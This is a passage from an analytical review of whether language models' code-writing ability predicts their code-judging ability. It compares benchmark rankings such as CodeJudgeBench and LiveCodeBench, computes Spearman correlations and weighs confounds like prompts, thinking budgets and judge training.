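A benchmark needs several versions of each program that behave identically, and a report of how often the verdict changes between them, to detect judges that respond to appearance. CodeJudgeBench does part of this by swapping the candidates and removing comments and surrounding text, and RM-Bench varies the style of the answers. Neither adds false claims to the code. It would also help to report separately how many correct and how many wrong programs a judge accepts, because average accuracy hid most of the effect of the "correct code" comment.

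The candidates should also include programs that can't run. CodeJudge-Eval includes 172 that don't compile, but its published scores don't show how many of them a judge accepted. For evaluations of a model's own answers, Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers that pass Python's syntax check next to every judge's score. This check needs no tests and doesn't run the code. It would have identified the damaged models immediately, but it can't detect a valid program that gives wrong results, such as the staircase candidate.

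Measuring a very low rate of false acceptance takes many wrong programs. A judge that rejected 300 independent wrong programs without a mistake could have a true false-acceptance rate of 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.04% would take about 7,500 such programs. A benchmark would also need many wrong answers to each problem to show whether the judge's errors cluster on particular problems.

The benchmark also needs enough correct programs to identify judges that reject too many of them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that prompts which ask for explanations and fixes can make a judge criticise correct code more. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) describes how to build graded sets by altering programs so that the quality of each result is known in advance. On such a set, judges ranked programs reasonably well but scored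 them systematically too low. Without calibration, a fixed pass mark would therefore reject some good programs.

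## Do the two rankings agree? The results side by side

Most of the researchers who built judging benchmarks tested only how well models judge code. The table lists their results alongside any writing scores that exist for the same models.

| Benchmark | Year | Format | Who wrote the programs | Writing scores for the same models | Order of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeJudge-Eval | 2024 | one program, three to nine labels | 16 models | problems solved, three models | GPT-3.5 level at writing, far behind at judging |
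| CriticBench | 2024 | one program, verdict | eight models | yes, 15 models | ρ = 0.65, or 0.82 without Phi-2 |
| CriticEval | 2024 | written critique | models of mixed quality | from CriticBench, eight models | same top three in the same order |
| Counterfeit study | 2024 | one program, verdict | three families of open models | pass rates per problem | GPT-4 first, three others level |
| JudgeBench | 2024 | pairs | GPT-4o | yes, four models | same order |
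| RewardBench | 2024 | pairs | people, with inserted bugs | none | larger chat models ahead within a family |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 2024 | pairs | four chat models | none | reward models on similar bases score 52% to 74% |
| CoderEval study | 2025 | one program, verdict | the eight judges, and people | the judges wrote the programs | GPT-4-turbo judges best, but all judge poorly |
| BigCodeReward | 2025 | pairs, labelled by votes | ten models | votes on the writers | proprietary models ahead at writing, not clearly at judging |
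| CodeJudgeBench | 2025 | pairs | seven models | none in the paper | ρ = 0.94 for six judges, calculated below |
| CR-Bench-v2 | 2026 | review of a pull request | developers | broad order only, four models | two stronger writers find more defects |

Only CriticBench has both scores for more than a handful of models, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. For newer judges, the writing scores have to come from another source.

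### Six judges with comparable writing scores

CodeJudgeBench is the best starting point because it is large and takes its problems from LiveCodeBench, a common test of code writing. However, Jiang and colleagues did not publish LiveCodeBench scores for their 26 judges, and scores from different testers are hard to combine. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 83.1% of the problems in version 6 according to the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), but 63.15% according to the *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests language models.

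It is safer to use one tester throughout. Vals AI used version 6, as Jiang and colleagues did, and its leaderboard includes seven of their judges. For six of them, it is reasonably clear which score to use:

| | Writing: LiveCodeBench | Rank | Judging: code-generation pairs | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.16 | 1 | 81.98 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 70.19 | 2 | 75.89 | 3 | 1 |
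| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.39 | 3 | 79.15 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.44 | 4 | 66.33 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.63 | 5 | 58.32 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.61 | 6 | 53.21 | 6 | 0 |

(The writing scores for Claude 4 and Claude 3.7 are those with thinking turned on, since Jiang and colleagues class them as thinking models. The scores without thinking give the same order.)

The squared differences add up to 2, so

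ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35) = 0.94

Only six of the 720 possible orders agree at least this well, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But with only six models, a rough 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1, and even that interval assumes the models are independent, although four are Claude models and two are Gemini models.

The high correlation also depends on the two weakest models, which are the only ones without thinking. Without them, ρ falls to 0.8, and a random order of the remaining four models would reach at least that in 4 of 24 cases. Among the top three models, ρ is 0.5. The comparison is good evidence that the two rankings separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, but it provides little evidence about the order of the top models.

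Claude 4 Sonnet fits the pattern worst. A straight line fitted to the six pairs of scores predicts a judging accuracy of about 70% for it, almost nine points below its actual accuracy. The other five models are all within 2.5 points of the line. Claude 4 Sonnet scored only two points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at writing code, a gap that could be chance, but 13 points higher at judging it. It also beat Claude 4 Opus at judging programs, repairs and tests, although Opus was eight points ahead at writing code.

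### The seventh judge, and DeepCoder

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the seventh judge on the leaderboard, but it has four different writing scores:

| Version of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Writing | ρ for all seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| September preview, thinking | 76.21 | 0.89 |
| September preview, no thinking | 75.06 | 0.89 |
| April preview, no thinking | 56.94 | 0.82 |
| April preview, thinking | 46.87 | 0.71 |

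The September version probably appeared after Jiang and colleagues ran their tests. The April version did worse with thinking than without it, and its answers were shorter, averaging 1,330 tokens instead of 5,220. Something probably went wrong in the run with thinking, perhaps because a length limit cut the answers short. One uncertain score can therefore move ρ from 0.89 to 0.71.

DeepCoder, a code specialist, could be an even worse fit than Claude 4 Sonnet. It reportedly writes code about as well as o3-mini, which scored 71.48% at Vals AI. If DeepCoder also scored about 71% there, it would rank second at writing, just ahead of Claude 4 Opus. But its judging accuracy is 65.93%, which would put it about 12 points below the line. Adding it to the six judges would lower ρ from 0.94 to 0.75. The 71% is only a plausible estimate, because the claim of parity comes without a score or a setting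 for o3-mini's thinking effort.

### Adding four Qwen models

Comparable code-writing scores are scarcer for open judges. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) translated LiveCodeBench into 11 more programming languages and tested three of the Qwen3 judges. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* has a score for a fourth judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

| | Writing, Python | Judging: code-generation pairs |
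|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 74.89 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 72.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3 | 71.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.4 | 58.87 |

The order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Using two sources is a weakness, but probably not a serious one here. Three other models appear in both sources, and their scores differ from one source to the other by 0.1, 0.6 and 8.0 points, all less than the 19 points by which Qwen2.5-Coder trails the next model.

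These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the first six judges. Ivanova and colleagues used only problems from February to May 2025, and models did worse on them than on Vals AI's larger set. Qwen3-235B scored 12 points lower and GPT-OSS-20B 17 points lower, though the settings may have differed as well. Raising the four Qwen scores by 12 to 17 points to compensate gives a ρ between 0.83 and 0.88 for all ten judges. Claude 4 Sonnet still has the largest gap between its two ranks, placing three or four places higher at judging than at writing.

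That still leaves out 16 of the 26 judges, including QwQ, AceReason, Phi-4 and the RM-R1 models, whose special training would make their code-writing scores particularly useful.

### How well do two writing rankings agree?

A ρ of 0.85 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two tests of code writing would agree. *Multi-LCB* allows that comparison because it gives every model the same problems in each language. Among the 14 model settings with the highest average scores, the Python ranking correlates with the Java ranking at ρ = 0.96, but with the Rust ranking at only 0.75.

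The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, for example, is first in Python with 74.0% and sixth in Rust with 47.7%. GPT-OSS-20B with little thinking is twelfth in Python and seventh in Rust. Nobody would infer from this that writing Python and writing Rust are unrelated abilities. A moderate disagreement between writing and judging is therefore weak evidence that they are separate. (These are not the same models as in CodeJudgeBench, and including weaker models would probably raise both figures.)

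### The models of 2026

For the leading models of 2026, only code-writing scores are readily available. There seem to be no CodeJudgeBench results for these models, and it is unclear whether any developer's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, includes both a code-writing score and a code-judging score.

LiveCodeBench would no longer be a good test of how well models write code. Vals AI has retired it because the scores are saturated. On the final leaderboard, dated 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.52%, and the tenth model is less than three points behind. GPT-5 mini scores 86.61%, ahead of the much newer GPT-5.5 (85.30%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (82.60%). A ranking of how well models judge code that differed from this order would not be very surprising.

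Two of the models that Li tested as judges of patches also have scores for writing code. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.60% at writing and averaged 62% accuracy as a judge, while GPT-5 mini scored 86.61% and averaged 60%. The order is the same, but both gaps are too small to mean much.

### Why neighbours swap places

A model that writes code much better than another usually judges code better too. Most of the exceptions are pairs of models that are close in ability, such as Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet.

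Lucky guesses are part of the reason, because they shrink differences in pairwise accuracy. If one judge recognises the correct program in ten more pairs out of 100 than another, and both guess on the rest, their accuracies differ by only five points. Qwen3-32B is 11 points ahead of Qwen3-8B at writing code but less than four points ahead at judging it. Small disturbances, such as position bias or an unsuitable prompt, can more easily change the order when scores are this close.

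Some larger gaps in writing ability don't show up in judging either. In Preference Proxy Evaluations, Claude 3.5 judged code no better than GPT-4o mini, although Vals AI scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 49.63% and GPT-4o mini at 26.42% for writing it. Both models judged close to chance on that set, so this case is weak evidence against the general pattern.

### Models tuned for code

DeepSeek-Coder scored low as a judge in the test by Zhao and colleagues mainly because it approved nearly every program. Although it is the best-known example of a code-trained model that writes code well but judges it poorly, its score is weak evidence that training on code causes this difference.

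Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a newer code specialist, scores low on both judging and writing code. Its judging accuracy is only 58.87%, and it solved only 27.4% of the problems in LiveCodeBench's version 6, which is weak by the standards of 2025.

DeepCoder is the best candidate, since training on code barely changed its judging. AceReason started from the same model and gained almost nine points, but its training also included maths. These cases suggest that training on code alone may not improve judging much, but they don't show that it makes judging worse.

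### Thinking models

Thinking is the factor most consistently associated with both judging and writing code well. All 17 thinking models in CodeJudgeBench judged better than the other nine judges. In *Multi-LCB*, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B solved 74.0% of the Python problems, compared with 43.8% for the version without thinking. Raising the thinking effort of GPT-OSS-120B from low to medium increased its score from 56.0% to 71.1%.

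However, thinking improves some models' code writing much more than others'. At Vals AI, it added less than three points to Claude 4 Sonnet's score and almost eight to Claude 4 Opus's, yet Sonnet is the better judge. Running each model on both tasks, with and without thinking, would show whether the models that gain more at writing also gain more at judging. Jiang and colleagues ran each judge in only one mode.

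If thinking helps models both write and judge code, the two rankings will agree more closely when a comparison includes both thinking and non-thinking models. That agreement reflects a real similarity between the two abilities, but the similarity could come from one shared habit, such as checking intermediate steps, rather than from a general understanding of code.

### Training to judge

RM-R1 and the Skywork critics gained little or nothing on code from being trained as judges. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, had more success with much smaller models. They had five small models write ten programs for each of 722 Java problems, then removed duplicates and incomplete answers. They trained four models, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, on 19,484 of these programs, labelled by tests, and evaluated them on 5,641 programs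 for 145 other problems.

None of the four small models was usable as a judge without training. After training, their agreement with the tests was between 0.45 and 0.57, measured by Cohen's kappa. GPT-4.1-mini, without special training, reached 0.54, recognising 84% of the correct programs and 77% of the wrong ones. The small models had clearly learned something, since always answering "wrong" would give a kappa of zero, even though about 70% of the programs were wrong.

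The judges may have learned something fairly narrow. The programs in the training and test sets came from the same five writers and the same benchmarks, so the judges could learn how these writers typically fail. The task was also easier than in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, where GPT-4-turbo reached a kappa of only 0.21 on Java. About three quarters of the new problems come from HumanEval and MBPP, whose functions don't depend on the rest of a project.

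Differences in training could explain the contrast with RM-R1. Crupi and colleagues started from models that could hardly do the task and trained them on exactly what they later tested. RM-R1 started from a thinking model that was already a decent judge, and its training data may have contained too little code. Training a model to judge seems most useful when the data closely match the task and the model starts out bad at it.

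### Could the prompt explain the disagreements?

Before attributing a difference between the rankings to different skills, one should rule out simpler causes. The prompt is one of the most important. Lin and colleagues tested ten of their models with three different prompts, and it is possible to compare the writing ranking with each of the resulting critique rankings:

| Critique prompt in CriticBench | ρ between writing and critique |
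|---|---|
| Verdict only, no worked examples | 0.56 |
| Analysis before the verdict, no worked examples | 0.70 |
| Worked examples | 0.78 |

(These figures cover all five domains, since Lin and colleagues give results for all three prompts only as overall averages.)

The writing and critique rankings agree most closely under the prompt with worked examples. Phi-2 is the exception, and without it ρ rises to 0.95. The critique rankings from the first and third prompts correlate at only 0.62, which is lower than the correlation between writing and critique under the third. Changing the prompt reorders the judges so much that a difference in skill can't explain all of the disagreement with the writing ranking.

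Newer models can also fail a test because of its format. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* includes a test in which models work out the inputs or outputs of short programs. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 15.2% on inputs, while the version without thinking scored 62.0% and the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 66.9%. At writing code, the order was reversed, with scores of 74.1%, 51.8% and 18.9% respectively. Since the thinking version was by far the best at writing, it more likely ran out of space or gave answers that the scoring program could not read than misunderstood the short programs so badly.

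The prompt is a less convincing explanation for the CodeJudgeBench results. The general-purpose judges all received the same pairwise prompt, which required a simple choice, and Claude 4 Sonnet still beat Claude 4 Opus on all three tasks.

### Sample size, range and thinking budgets

Small samples explain only some of the disagreements. JudgeBench has too few code pairs to separate models with similar scores, but CodeJudgeBench is far larger. On CodeJudgeBench, Claude 4 Sonnet leads Claude 4 Opus by 3.3 points in judging programs, about two and a half standard errors if the results are independent. It leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points, far more than chance would explain.

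The range of models also affects the correlation, which falls from 0.94 to 0.5 among the top judges. CriticBench's ρ is probably higher because its models range from LLaMA-2 7B to GPT-4, and almost any two tests of ability would rank GPT-4 above LLaMA-2 7B. A single value of ρ is therefore not enough to determine how closely writing and judging are related.

Unequal thinking budgets are the most serious alternative explanation for the newer results. At Vals AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used an average of 8,830 tokens per problem, Claude 4 Opus 5,820 and Claude 4 Sonnet 3,340. With as many tokens as the others, Claude 4 Sonnet might have written better code and been less of an outlier. Vals AI also had to limit the length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers because they took so long, which may have lowered its score.

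Different thinking budgets can't explain why Claude 4 Sonnet was only three points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at writing code, because both wrote it without thinking. They could still explain part of the 13-point gap in judging if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a smaller thinking budget as a judge. To rule this out, a researcher would have to give every model the same budget for both tasks, or at least report how many tokens each one used.

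### The case that judging follows general ability

The best argument for this view is that the same broad order appears among GPT-4 and the LLaMA-2 models in CriticBench, the four solvers in JudgeBench, the six proprietary judges above and the four Qwen models. The benchmarks differ in their format, their problems and where their programs came from, so a single flaw is unlikely to have produced the same result in all of them.

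Measurement problems are also a plausible cause of many of the exceptions. DeepSeek-Coder and Phi-2 tended to approve programs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has a doubtful writing score. After allowing for such problems, the writing and judging rankings agree about as well as a Python ranking agrees with a Rust ranking. If two models have very different writing scores and no judging scores are available, the better writer is probably the better judge.

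### The case that judging is partly separate

Training provides the best evidence for this view because it can change one ability more than the other. OffsetBias and Skywork, for example, judged very differently despite having similar base models. Chat training raised the critique scores of the smaller LLaMA-2 models much more than their writing scores, but perhaps only because it made them more likely to reject programs.

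The results of Crupi and colleagues are harder to explain by a change in how readily the judges reject programs, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections both lower kappa. One of their judges has only half a billion parameters and almost certainly writes much worse code than GPT-4.1-mini, yet it judged the same programs nearly as well or better. They also report that the four trained judges performed similarly, while the small models they used as writers varied more. If judging depended entirely on general ability, training on a few thousand labelled programs per writer should not have closed the gap with a far larger model.

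Among models not specially trained as judges, Claude 4 Sonnet is the clearest exception to the agreement between the two rankings, and DeepCoder may be another. Gu and colleagues found that older models judged code no better on problems they usually solved. This also suggests that skill at writing code doesn't guarantee skill at judging it, although the two rankings could still be similar.
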